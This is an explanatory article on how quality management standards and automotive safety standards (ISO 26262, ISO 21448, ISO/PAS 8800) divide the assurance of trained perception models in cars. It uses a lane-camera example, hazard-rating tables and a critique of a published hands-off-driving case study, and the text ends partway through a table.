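# How the assurance of AI in road vehicles is divided between quality management and safety standards

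## The standards and guidelines that apply to AI in a vehicle

Many components in a modern car are trained instead of programmed. A neural network, for instance, learns from example images to find the lane or recognize a pedestrian. Assuring such a component means producing evidence, which someone outside the team can check, that it meets its requirements and does not create an unreasonable risk of harm. No single standard covers all of this work. Quality management standards deal with how a company runs its development and production, and safety standards deal with the harm a vehicle function could do. In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) added ISO/PAS 8800, which deals with AI in road vehicles. The documents come from different committees and overlap in places, and a supplier can satisfy one of them completely while falling well short of another.

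An *AI component* is the part of a vehicle system whose behaviour comes from a trained model, together with the processing before and after the model. ISO/PAS 8800 calls this an "AI system".

### One camera, and who must show what about it

One example is a forward-facing camera whose trained model finds the lane markings in each image. The model passes their position to a lane-keeping function, which corrects the steering when the car drifts. A carmaker buys the camera from the supplier that builds it.

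The supplier's management has to show a certification auditor that the company is run properly. The auditor checks its quality management system, which is the set of rules, roles and records an organisation uses to make products that consistently meet requirements. The general standard for these systems is ISO 9001. The scope of ISO's *Quality management systems* (2026), the final draft of the newest edition, describes the requirements as generic and applicable to any organisation, whatever it makes. IATF 16949, from the International Automotive Task Force (IATF), adds requirements for the car industry. A supplier can earn both certificates without an auditor running the lane model on an image.

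The project team has to show that it develops in an orderly way. Carmakers check this with Automotive SPICE, a model for rating development processes that comes from VDA QMC, the quality management centre of the German car industry association. VDA QMC's *Automotive SPICE Process Assessment / Reference Model* (2026) defines process assessment as "a disciplined evaluation of an organizational unit's processes for product development". Assessors rate each process from level 0 (incomplete) to level 5 (innovating). Four of the processes concern machine learning (requirements analysis, architecture, training and model testing), and another covers the management of training data. An assessor will therefore check whether the team wrote down what the lane model should do, kept control of its images and tested the trained model against its requirements. A good rating makes a good model more likely,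 but it does not establish that this particular model copes with wet roads. The machine learning processes are also fairly new. *Critical Analysis of ASPICE® 4.0 Machine Learning Engineering Process Requirements* (Lami and Falcini, 2026) describes those in version 4.0 as a first baseline and offers its critique as input for improving them.

The engineers who build the model may follow a machine learning quality guideline, which covers how to specify, train and test the model. A prominent example is from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST). Someone must also show that the camera, as part of this car, will not hurt people. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 apply to this task, as does ISO/PAS 8800 where those two need adapting to AI.

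### Two meanings of "QM"

The abbreviation "QM" causes much confusion in this field because it stands for both a company's quality management system and a rating in ISO 26262.

The rating comes from the hazard analysis, in which engineers assess each hazardous event by its severity, exposure and controllability. The event receives either an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest), or a QM rating. An ASIL requires safety measures that become stricter as the level rises. QM means that ISO 26262 requires no such measures for that event and that ordinary quality management suffices. Suppose the lane camera feeds both the steering and a dashboard display of the lane. Steering into oncoming traffic will get an ASIL, but a badly drawn line on the display may well get QM, even though both functions use the same camera and the same model.

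A supplier's statement that "the perception software is QM" could mean that the company developed the software under a certified quality management system, or that nobody has assigned an ASIL to it. The certificate applies to the company and covers everything it makes, including ASIL D parts, since ISO 26262 expects a quality management system of every organisation that does safety work. The QM rating applies only to one use of the software in one vehicle, and it can change when the carmaker connects the same output to a new function. A buyer who confuses the two may think the certificate is enough to show that the software is safe. Some teams make the opposite mistake and treat a QM rating as permission to skip the ordinary quality management on which the rating relies.

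AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2023) addresses the quality of a trained product, rather than a company's certification or an ISO 26262 rating. An entry in the OECD's database of AI initiatives, *ML Quality Management Guideline* (2025), lists the guideline's quality goals as safety, performance and fairness, so the guideline covers safety even though its title mentions only quality.

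### Functional safety and SOTIF

Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. For example, a memory fault might freeze the camera's image buffer on a picture of a straight road. As the car enters a bend, the model would keep detecting straight lines, and the lane-keeping function would steer as if the road were straight. Engineers have well-understood remedies for such faults, such as a counter on each image that reveals the freeze and switches the steering assistance off. Functional safety also covers systematic faults, which are built in by mistake and recur whenever the same conditions do, such as a programming error that freezes the image under certain conditions.

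The scope of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, a draft for the third edition of ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour. It expressly excludes something that matters just as much for AI, a system's "nominal performance", which is how well the system does its job when nothing is wrong with it.

SOTIF, the safety of the intended functionality, addresses that gap. On a wet road in low evening sun, a strip of tar sealing a crack can shine brighter than the worn lane paint beside it. If the model using the same camera reports the tar as a lane marking, the car follows it towards the verge. The sensor, processor and code have all worked as built, but the function is not good enough for the situation. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards from "functional insufficiencies",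 which can lie in a component's performance or in its specification. The tar error comes from a performance insufficiency. If the team had never learned that the car would be sold in a country that marks roadworks in yellow, the resulting errors would come from an insufficiency of specification.

SOTIF also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as when a driver trusts the lane keeping enough to read messages. The scope of the working draft for a second edition excludes cybersecurity threats, deliberate abuse of a function, faults that ISO 26262 covers, and older functions, such as airbags, for which engineers already have trusted methods.

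### Why a trained model strains both

A programmer writes a conventional lane detector using rules about brightness, width and curvature. A reviewer can find the line of code that decides whether a bright strip counts as paint, ask where its threshold came from, and check that a test covers it. Much of ISO 26262's approach to software relies on being able to trace a requirement through design and code to a test.

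In a trained detector, the chain breaks in the middle. The code that runs the network is ordinary and may contain no errors. The decision about the tar strip comes from a very large number of numerical weights, which an algorithm adjusted until the outputs matched the training images. No line of code defines a lane marking. The team could not easily have written one, because they lacked a full description of every worn, wet, shadowed or half-covered marking when they turned to machine learning.

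*AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research, standards and regulation, traces the difficulty to the assumptions behind a system. Engineers normally state these explicitly and then verify that the system works as long as they hold. According to the survey, a trained model's assumptions are contained in its architecture and training data, while the test data reflect assumptions about where the system may operate. For the lane camera, "markings are white" might appear in no document and still be true of every image the team collected. Ullrich and colleagues conclude that verification has to cover data too, for example by monitoring whether the images a car's camera captures on the road still resemble those it was trained on. They acknowledge that how to do this systematically still needs research.

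They also warn in their survey that adapting a pre-trained model to a new task changes its weights and therefore its behaviour, so earlier proofs and validations no longer hold. ISO 26262 offers two routes for reusing existing parts, the qualification of software components and the argument that a part is "proven in use". Both fit an adapted model poorly because they make most sense for a part that stays the same.

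ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), addresses performance, but it is difficult to apply to a trained model. SOTIF work depends on finding the conditions that expose a weakness, and a trained model's design offers few hints about where to look. An engineer who knows that a detector relies on a brightness threshold will immediately think of low sun. If the detector is a neural network, the engineer has to discover problem conditions, such as a tar strip on the road, through testing or from someone who has already encountered them.

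ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), states in its introduction that ISO 26262 is sufficient on its own for some AI technology. For the rest, it says that detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk are "not possible" because applications vary so widely and the technology changes so fast. The document instead gives guidance on tailoring or extending the two older standards, and principles for building an assurance argument, a structured case that links the claim of safety to the evidence for it. Two suppliers could therefore both follow the document and produce rather different evidence.

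### The documents and their status in late 2026

Nearly all of these documents are changing at once, so a contract or safety plan should name the edition it means.

| Document | Publisher | Current edition | Subject | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001 | ISO | September 2026 | Quality management systems in any organisation | New; certificates to the 2015 edition run out by 30 September 2029 |
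| IATF 16949 | IATF | 2016 | Quality management systems in the car industry | In force; second edition due mid-2027 |
| Automotive SPICE | VDA QMC | 4.0 (November 2023), with 4.1 due summer 2026 | Rating of development processes | Changing over to 4.1; assessment guidelines for 4.1 on sale since July 2026 |
| Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline | AIST | Third English edition, January 2023 | Quality of products that use machine learning | Fourth edition also in use |
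| ISO 26262 | ISO | 2018 | Functional safety | In force; third edition in preparation, Part 8 at the draft ballot |
| ISO 21448 | ISO | June 2022 | SOTIF | In force; second edition at the working-draft stage |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | ISO | December 2024 | Safety of AI in road vehicles | In force, "to be revised"; a new ISO 8800 series has begun |
| ISO/TS 5083 | ISO | April 2025 | Safety of automated driving, levels 3 and 4 | In force, "to be revised"; revision project open |
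| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | ISO and IEC | January 2024 | Functional safety and AI in all industries | Current; successor series ISO/IEC TS 22440 in preparation |

ISO 9001 was the first of the quality standards to be revised. Its new edition came out on 16 September 2026, according to *Training in 2027*, a guide from the training company Behaviour, and the certification body DNV gives the end date for old certificates. IATF (2026) lists stronger quality assurance for embedded software as one of five priorities for the next edition of IATF 16949, but does not mention machine learning. In May, VDA QMC (2026) announced that Automotive SPICE 4.1 would come out in the summer, and VDA's *Automotive SPICE Guidelines* (2026), dated July, are already based on it. The fourth edition of the AIST guideline appears in an appendix to a guidebook on data quality that Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) issued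 in May 2026.

ISO/PAS 8800 is due for revision, but the 2024 edition still stands. On 10 February 2026 ISO moved it to stage 90.92, "to be revised", which means that the committee intends to replace the text. Two early revision projects ended without producing a new edition. On 7 October 2026 ISO registered two new projects, this time for full International Standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will cover definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will cover general requirements. Later parts may follow on particular methods such as machine learning. Registration is close to the beginning of the process, so a project that starts now will have to use the 2024 text. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, shows how to apply it to an object detector, which is similar to the lane camera.

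The third edition of ISO 26262 is further along. The twelve-week ballot on its Part 8 opened on 14 October 2026 and so runs into January 2027. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted publication no earlier than 2027.

ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), covers level 3 automation, where the car drives itself but a person must take over on request, and level 4, where no one in the car has to take over. The document, including its annex on AI, applies if the carmaker uses the camera in a level 3 motorway pilot, but not if the camera is used for lane keeping while the driver supervises.

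ISO/IEC TR 5469 is not specific to vehicles, but ISO/PAS 8800 adapts much of its framework to them. The successor to TR 5469 grew out of a complaint, recorded by BSI in the project proposal, that existing cross-industry functional safety standards do not deal comprehensively with AI. The comment period for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, a committee draft that gives examples of application, closed in April 2026.

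### What kind of authority these documents have

The letters before a document's number indicate how much agreement it required. A full International Standard, such as ISO 26262, needs 75% of the votes that national standards bodies cast on its draft (ISO, 2026). A publicly available specification (PAS) is a faster format for urgent needs and requires agreement among a narrower circle of experts. ISO keeps a PAS for at most six years before converting it into a more permanent document or withdrawing it. ISO charges 227 Swiss francs for the 172-page ISO/PAS 8800, despite the term "publicly available". A technical specification (TS) is also a step below a full standard, while a technical report (TR) only informs and, as the testing company Nemko points out, contains no mandatory requirements.

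Even a full standard such as ISO 26262 is voluntary, and these documents bind companies mostly through contracts. A carmaker can require a supplier to hold an IATF 16949 certificate, set the Automotive SPICE level that a camera project must reach and specify the ASIL for a steering function. Carmakers also add their own customer-specific requirements, which suppliers and others consistently describe to the IATF as a significant challenge. The companies that write the rules often use them too. For example, the core team that VDA QMC lists for its Automotive SPICE work includes Audi, BMW and Mercedes-Benz, as well as suppliers such as Bosch and NVIDIA.

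Manufacturers also face pressure to follow the published standards when they seek approval, because officials need criteria for judging whether a driving function is safe, and the standards are the obvious source. A manufacturer may use a different method, but must then explain why it is at least as good. Following a standard does not remove a company's legal duties.

The date a project began can matter more than the dates in the table. The draft third edition of ISO 26262 exempts systems that were on sale or in development before its publication, and ISO/TS 5083 has a similar rule. A lane camera whose development started in 2026 can therefore stay with the 2018 edition for its whole life, unless the carmaker's contract requires the third edition or a later change to the camera brings it under that edition.

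## Rating the hazard, and what a QM rating leaves out

Under any edition of ISO 26262, safety work on a function such as lane keeping starts with a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Engineers list the ways the function could malfunction, consider each malfunction in particular driving situations and rate the danger. The resulting ASIL or QM rating does not affect whether ISO 21448 applies, and a team that overlooks this may never examine the errors a trained model is most likely to make.

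### From a malfunction to a rating

In 2018 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, published a HARA for automated lane centering, which steers continuously to hold the car in its lane and is closely related to lane keeping. The analysts listed 24 things the system has to do, such as detecting the left lane marking. For each one they asked what would happen if the system failed to do it, did too much or too little of it, did it intermittently, and so on. This produced 153 malfunctions, 113 of which could endanger the vehicle. Many of them have the same outcome, so the analysts ended up with five hazards, including too little steering, too much steering and an unexpected shutdown.

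They then considered the hazards in 48 driving situations, which differed in speed, road type, driver's manoeuvre and presence of pedestrians. ISO 26262 requires three ratings for each hazardous event, meaning a hazard in a particular situation. Severity (S) is the extent of the injuries. Exposure (E) is how likely the car is to be in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability (C) is how well the driver, or anyone else involved, can avoid the harm by reacting in time.

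| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
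| 4 | (no such class) | High probability | (no such class) |

Exposure measures how common the driving situation is, not how likely the camera is to fail. NHTSA's analysts gave high-speed driving on a divided highway E4 because it takes up more than 10% of operating time, and that rating would be the same however often the camera failed.

The three classes together give the rating:

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
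|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | ASIL A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | ASIL A | ASIL B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | ASIL A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | ASIL A | ASIL B |
| S2 | E4 | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | ASIL A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | ASIL A | ASIL B |
| S3 | E3 | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C |
| S3 | E4 | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |

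The ratings in the table follow the sum of the three class numbers. A total of 7 means ASIL A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D, while anything lower means QM. Half of the 36 combinations are QM. An event in class 0 on any of the scales is not in the table and needs no ASIL.

Assumptions about the driver can change a rating considerably. In one NHTSA example, a car steers too little at more than 100 km/h on a divided highway, leaves the road and hits a rigid obstacle. The car has a Level 2 system, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. The analysts rated the crash S3 and the situation E4. They chose C3 for a driver who is not paying attention, which gives ASIL D. For systems designed to keep the driver engaged, the rating was ASIL B, which corresponds to C1 at S3 and E4. When a hazard has different ratings in different situations, the highest one applies.

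### What a QM rating permits

For a hazardous event rated QM, ISO 26262 does not require a safety goal, which is the top-level requirement from which the other safety requirements follow. It also does not require a safe state for the system to fall back to.

A hazard rated QM can still cause severe injuries. Three of the QM combinations in the table have severity S3, which includes death. As NHTSA points out, such a hazard is rated low because the situation is rare or people can control it.

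The rating also covers only malfunctions, because ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), which contains the HARA, excludes nominal performance from its scope. NHTSA's analysts likewise left out perception failures and poor lighting conditions, except where a malfunction in the electronics was the cause. Even their ASIL D ratings therefore do not cover a camera model that mistakes a strip of tar for a lane marking.

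### The SOTIF risk evaluation

Clause 6 of ISO 21448 has a separate evaluation for hazards that arise without a fault. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023), from the German Aerospace Center, examines it closely. Engineers estimate severity and controllability as in ISO 26262, but ask only whether each is zero. If the event would harm nobody, or if people can generally control it, they document the evidence and need not analyse the event further. If both ratings are above zero, they must set an acceptance criterion and look for the weaknesses and conditions that could cause the event. The evaluation leaves out exposure and does not produce an ASIL.

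In the tar example, the car drifts towards the verge. Somebody could get hurt, and a driver who is slow to react may not correct the steering in time, so both ratings are above zero. The team then has to estimate the remaining risk and decide whether it is acceptable.

All 18 QM combinations in the HARA table have a severity and a controllability of at least 1, so each calls for an acceptance criterion under ISO 21448 if a functional insufficiency can cause the same event as the malfunction. The need for this criterion is the main thing a QM rating leaves out.

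Putze and colleagues think the evaluation can be seen as a regression from the ASIL scheme. It counts both a bruise and a fatal crash as "above zero", and Putze and colleagues found no general reason in the standard for dropping exposure or for reducing the other two ratings to a yes or no. They also note that S0 cannot strictly apply to any hazard, because a hazard is by definition something that can lead to harm. These criticisms are fair for a method of ranking risks, but as a filter the evaluation is cautious, because it exempts very few hazards from further work. The team can also consider exposure later, when it decides how much testing a hazard needs.

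ISO (2022) defines an acceptance criterion as one "representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk". It can be a number, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour, or it can be qualitative. For a lane-keeping function that steers when it should not, ISO suggests a comparison with a gust of side wind. If experience shows that drivers can handle the gust, the comparison helps to set a limit on how strongly the function may steer. ISO 21448 names several principles that can justify a criterion:

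- GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", allows a new system if its overall risk is not significantly higher than that of comparable existing systems.
- Positive risk balance (PRB) requires the safety benefits of the system to outweigh the new risks it brings, usually in comparison with human drivers.
- ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", requires the developer to keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would take an unreasonable sacrifice.
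- MEM, "minimal endogenous mortality", requires that the system add no more than a small fraction to the natural death rate of the age group in which that rate is lowest.

The choice of principle can change whether a risk is acceptable. Under GAMAB, a system may carry a higher risk from one hazard if it reduces others enough to compensate, whereas ALARP would still require any reasonable reduction in that risk. ISO 21448 also requires that no known scenario lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users, which limits how far a low average risk can offset a high risk in one scenario. For example, under the standard's 2019 predecessor, an emergency braking system that always brakes too hard at one particular structure would be unacceptable even if such events were very rare across the whole fleet.

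### A hands-off feature on the wrong road

The two evaluations can differ greatly on the same event. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, give the example of a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Motorways are part of the feature's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work. A machine-learning perception module helps to check whether the car is inside that domain, and the car offers the feature only if it is.

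In the example, the car is on a road that looks like a motorway and runs close to one. The module wrongly places the car on the motorway, the car offers hands-off driving, and the driver accepts. The feature then computes a wrong path, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle or an object.

In their HARA, Abbaspour and colleagues rate this unintended activation S2, E2 and C2, which means QM. In place of a safety goal, they note that the event is not safety relevant because the driver is responsible for activating the feature only where it is safe. They assign the same S2 and C2 in their SOTIF analysis. Since both are above zero, ISO 21448 requires an assessment of the residual risk.

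Other inputs would have changed the ASIL and left the SOTIF result alone:

| Assumption | Ratings | ISO 26262 result | SOTIF residual risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | S2, E2, C2 | QM | Required |
| Such roads are more common | S2, E3, C2 | ASIL A | Required |
| Such roads are part of everyday driving | S2, E4, C2 | ASIL B | Required |
| Drivers struggle to take over | S2, E2, C3 | ASIL A | Required |
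| The crash is more severe | S3, E2, C2 | ASIL A | Required |
| Drivers can generally control the event | S2, E2, C0 | No ASIL | Not required, given evidence for C0 |

One step up on any of the three scales would change the rating from QM to ASIL A, and another team could easily take that step. NHTSA's analysts chose S3 for two crashes that follow when a car leaves its lane, an impact with a fixed obstacle at over 100 km/h and a head-on collision at medium speed. The exposure rating depends on where the carmaker sells the car, since some regions have far more roads running alongside motorways than others. A buyer who sees only "QM" can't tell how close the event came to getting an ASIL.

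### What the example establishes

Abbaspour and colleagues use the example to argue that AI components with a QM rating still need a SOTIF analysis. The example shows that a QM event can require a residual risk assessment, but not that the risk is too high. They assume, for discussion, that the first estimate of the residual risk exceeds the acceptance criterion, and they derive further requirements from that assumption. They did not measure how often the module confuses the two roads or how drivers react when it does. A real project might find the mistake so rare, or so easy to notice, that the feature is acceptable as it stands.

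They are also inconsistent about the condition that triggers the assessment. In some places severity *and* controllability must be above zero, while in others, including the conclusion, severity *or* controllability is enough. An event that could hurt someone but that practically any driver can control would need an assessment only under the "or" version. The "and" version is correct, because in the 2019 predecessor of ISO 21448, ISO treats the risk as acceptable if the event is "controllable in general" or if there is "no resulting harm", so both ratings have to be above zero before more work is necessary. Putze and colleagues describe the 2022 edition in the same way, as does *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which presents a method for analysing SOTIF errors in AI-based driving functions.

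The hands-off example passes either version of the test, so the error doesn't affect it. But the error leads to a false general claim elsewhere in the paper, that a SOTIF hazard with S1 or C1 has no functional safety counterpart. In the HARA table, S1 with E4 and C3 gives ASIL B, and so does S3 with E4 and C1. The claim holds only for events that are both S1 and C1.

A QM rating applies to one use, so a HARA of unintended activation does not settle the rating of the whole perception module. If the module also supplies the lane position to the steering, it may inherit requirements from other hazards, and NHTSA rated excessive steering ASIL D at every level of automation from 1 to 5. Abbaspour and colleagues themselves mention front camera failures as a typical case of ASIL B. A supplier can call the module QM only after checking that no function that uses it passes down an ASIL.

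### Whether drivers can carry the responsibility

The remark that the driver is responsible does not fit easily into a HARA, because none of the three ratings covers responsibility. Controllability is about whether people can avoid the harm in time, and a legally responsible driver may still be unable to do so. S2, E2 and C2 give QM without the remark, so it matters only if the analysts relied on it when they chose C2.

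The driver is supposed to know whether the road is suitable before switching the feature on. In this example the car has just offered the feature, and most people would take the offer as confirmation that the road is suitable, so the driver's check is not independent of the module's mistake. Abbaspour and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that drivers may not know the conditions for safe activation, which undermines the remark in their HARA.

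The activation belongs in the SOTIF analysis even if it is called a driver error. ISO classes it as direct misuse when a driver activates a system outside the operational design domain given in the user manual, whether or not the car has a location check that should prevent it. Reasonably foreseeable direct misuse counts as a potential triggering condition, something in a scenario that can set off the hazardous behaviour. One can argue about whether accepting the car's own offer is misuse at all, but the activation belongs in the analysis either way.

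Once the feature is on, the driver has to watch the road and step in when needed. NHTSA cites a study in which disengaged drivers took about 0.7 seconds to steer after a warning, and others suggesting that drivers need about 10 seconds to return their attention to the road. In the hands-off example there may be no warning, because the system has not detected a problem. NHTSA's analysts doubted driver attention enough to rate Level 2 systems twice. Four of their five hazards rose from ASIL B to ASIL D when they assumed a disengaged driver, and the fifth was already at D.

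Hands-off driving makes the assumption harder to defend, but not impossible. Cars commonly check that drivers are engaged by sensing their grip on the steering wheel, which a hands-off feature rules out. A camera can monitor the driver's face instead, and a driver with free hands can still watch the road. C2 may well be right for a car with good driver monitoring, but the team needs evidence, such as trials in which drivers notice the wrong path and take the wheel in time. If the trials go badly, the controllability rating becomes C3 and the hazard is rated ASIL A.

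Analysts will probably keep making this judgement for some time. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes dividing controllability into measurable parts, but only for higher levels of automation. Hands-off Level 2 features would keep the existing rating, which depends on what a human can do.

### Practice or standards at fault

Many functional safety engineers would object that the example reveals no gap in the standards, because a QM rating is only meant to cover malfunctions. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) pointed out that machine learning can create hazards without any malfunction, and recommended that ISO 26262 widen its definition of a hazard to include them. The 2018 edition kept the narrow definition, and ISO 21448 now covers these hazards. Its evaluation does not depend on the ASIL, so a QM rating gives no exemption from it. In the hands-off example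 the standards worked as intended, because the engineers applied ISO 21448 and flagged the event.

On this view the problem is how people use the ratings. Abbaspour and colleagues partly agree, since they call the belief that QM components are free of SOTIF hazards a misunderstanding. The engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA sees similar habits with ISO 26262 in general. Its slides, *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2024), note that people use the term "ASIL" too readily without its context and that "tick box" mentalities persist after nearly 20 years of experience with the standard.

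The objection is largely right. Abbaspour and colleagues identify a real mistake, but they give no figures on how often companies make it, and their example does not require a change to either standard. They also recommend a "full SOTIF assessment" for every AI perception component, which is more than ISO 21448 requires. If the lane camera is used only to draw a line on the dashboard, the team may be able to show that a wrong line harms nobody and end the assessment there.

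The mistake is understandable. The HARA comes early in a project and produces a short label that fits into a supplier's specification, whereas the SOTIF evaluation produces no such label. A supplier who receives a specification marked "QM", with no mention of SOTIF, has little reason to ask for more. Carmakers can prevent this without waiting for a new edition by recording the SOTIF result next to the ASIL for each hazardous event and giving suppliers both.

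### Why a higher ASIL would not fix the model

If a team is uneasy about a QM rating and gives the component an ASIL as a precaution, the work will be stricter, but much of the extra effort will go into the wrong problem.

If the Qualcomm engineers had developed their perception module to ASIL D, they would have reviewed and tested the code more thoroughly and added stronger protection against hardware failures. The car's computer would then run the trained model very reliably. But if the model could not distinguish the motorway from the road beside it, the car would still offer hands-off driving on the wrong road.

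The reason is an assumption behind ISO 26262, which *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes as the implicit belief that a system is safe if it perfectly implements its design intent. ISO confirms in the introduction to ISO 21448 that the ISO 26262 series assumes the intended functionality is safe and deals with deviations from it. The assumption is reasonable for a conventional airbag controller because engineers understand well what the controller should do. For a trained perception model, the hardest question is often whether the intended function is good enough.

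ISO distinguishes insufficiencies from faults because they need different measures, though it concedes that a badly trained model could be considered a systematic fault, which ISO 26262 already covers. More code review does little for a model trained on too few roads of a certain kind. Better training data can help, as can a second source of information or tighter limits on where the feature is available. A high ASIL may lead to closer scrutiny of the specification, which may reveal the missing roads as a lucky side effect.

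Abbaspour and colleagues choose the second source of information. They require the car to confirm its location with several kinds of sensing, and later turn this into numerical requirements for the module. ISO 26262 then applies again, because the safeguard can itself fail. The 2019 predecessor of ISO 21448 illustrates the division with a limit on how hard an emergency braking system may brake. ISO counts the limit as part of the intended behaviour, which the SOTIF analysis has to examine, and leaves failures in implementing the limit to standards such as ISO 26262. For the location check, the SOTIF analysis would have to show that the combined sensors can distinguish the two roads, and a HARA would have to cover what happens when a sensor fails.

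## Deciding which safety standard covers a wrong output

A hazard analysis identifies what could go wrong with a vehicle function, but a team still has to decide which standard covers a particular error. Suppose a lane camera reports a strip of tar as a lane marking. The steering receives the same wrong position whether a memory cell has failed, a software tool has corrupted the model while preparing it for the vehicle's chip, or the training images included too few wet roads. Each cause needs a different remedy, so ISO/PAS 8800 divides the work between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 by cause.

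### The steps of the decision

The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 contains the rules for this division, though not as a checklist. A team can apply them in four steps:

1. Rate the hazards of the vehicle function. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves this to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, or to a more specific document such as ISO/TS 5083.
2. Check whether anyone could foreseeably assign safety requirements to the AI component. If not, ISO/PAS 8800 is not relevant to it.
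3. Check whether the technology is simple enough for ISO 26262 alone.
4. If it isn't, sort the possible errors by cause. Malfunctions fall under ISO 26262, with clauses tailored to AI. Functional insufficiencies fall under ISO 21448, with its concepts extended to AI.

According to ISO, safety requirements can apply to AI in two ways. The AI may perform the function itself, as when the lane model supplies the position for the steering, or it may serve as a safety mechanism, such as a separate network that warns when the camera image looks unlike the training data. Foreseeable safety requirements also count, so a supplier who sells the camera for a dashboard display but knows that customers also use it for steering can hardly claim that the AI will never receive a safety requirement.

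The requirement does not need an ASIL. In Qualcomm's hands-off example, Abbaspour and colleagues rated the event QM, but their SOTIF analysis produced a requirement that the car confirm its location with diverse sensing. They assigned this requirement to the perception module, which therefore falls under ISO/PAS 8800 even though it has no ASIL.

ISO limits the document to AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI, such as an automatic image labeller.

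### Usage levels and technology classes

The check for simple technology comes from ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It classifies AI by usage level, which depends on the job the AI does, and by technology class, which depends on how far existing safety standards can cover the technology.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), a paper from outside the car industry, describes both ends of the usage scale. At level A1, the AI is part of a safety system and makes decisions automatically. At level D, it is not part of the safety function and cannot affect it. The paper places its own AI, which forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread, at level D because an independent, conventional system performs the emergency shutdown. Another assessor might dispute this, since operators see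 the forecast and a wrong one could delay their reaction. The same doubt applies to a lane display that a driver relies on in fog. ISO relates its own two uses of AI, as the function and as a safety mechanism, to levels A1, A2 and C.

The technology classes run from I to III. Engineers can develop and review a Class I technology with existing methods, a Class II technology only partly, and a Class III technology not at all. ISO equates Class I with AI for which ISO 26262 is sufficient. A small decision tree could plausibly be in Class I, because a reviewer can read each of its thresholds as easily as a line of code. But the class also depends on the task, so the same tree might not qualify if nobody could fully specify what it should do. The lane network would not be in Class I, because a reviewer cannot read it that way and nobody can fully specify its task.

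### How clean the division is

The August 2024 final draft of ISO/PAS 8800 names three parts of ISO 26262 for tailoring: Part 4 on system development, Part 6 on software and Part 8 on supporting processes such as change management. The published text refers only to "relevant clauses" of the series, but UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* still lists the same three parts. Part 5, on hardware, is not among them, which suggests that it applies to a chip running a neural network much as to any other chip.

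Some papers do not accept a clean separation between malfunctions and insufficiencies. *STEAM & MoSAFE* treats the functional insufficiencies of components as a subject of both standards, though it finds that ISO 26262 covers those of AI components too thinly. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects to having two frameworks because teams must spend extra effort keeping the activities and documents of both consistent. It also notes that noise is normal in a working sensor, and therefore not a fault, but that a safety concept under ISO 26262 still has to cope with it. The paper finds no measure in that standard for validating that the concept does so.

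These complaints about cost and overlap are reasonable, but the cause of a wrong output still has to be found because it determines which remedy will work.

### From root cause to vehicle hazard

ISO 26262 describes a chain from fault to error to failure. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can make a part fail. An error is a difference between a computed or measured value and the correct one, and a failure is the end of the intended behaviour.

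The SOTIF chain starts without anything abnormal. A triggering condition, such as low sun on a wet road, activates an insufficiency in the model. The model produces a wrong output, which contributes to hazardous behaviour by the vehicle. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compares the two chains and calls the wrong outputs in the SOTIF chain "output insufficiencies".

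Clause 6.7 of ISO/PAS 8800 deals with both kinds of cause. It contains a cause-and-effect chain, classes of root causes and a classification of errors by their effect on safety. The document's scope names output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. For the strip of tar, they might look like this:

| | Random hardware error | Systematic error | Output insufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
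| Root cause | A memory cell fails | A conversion tool mishandles one layer of the network | Few training images show tar in low sun |
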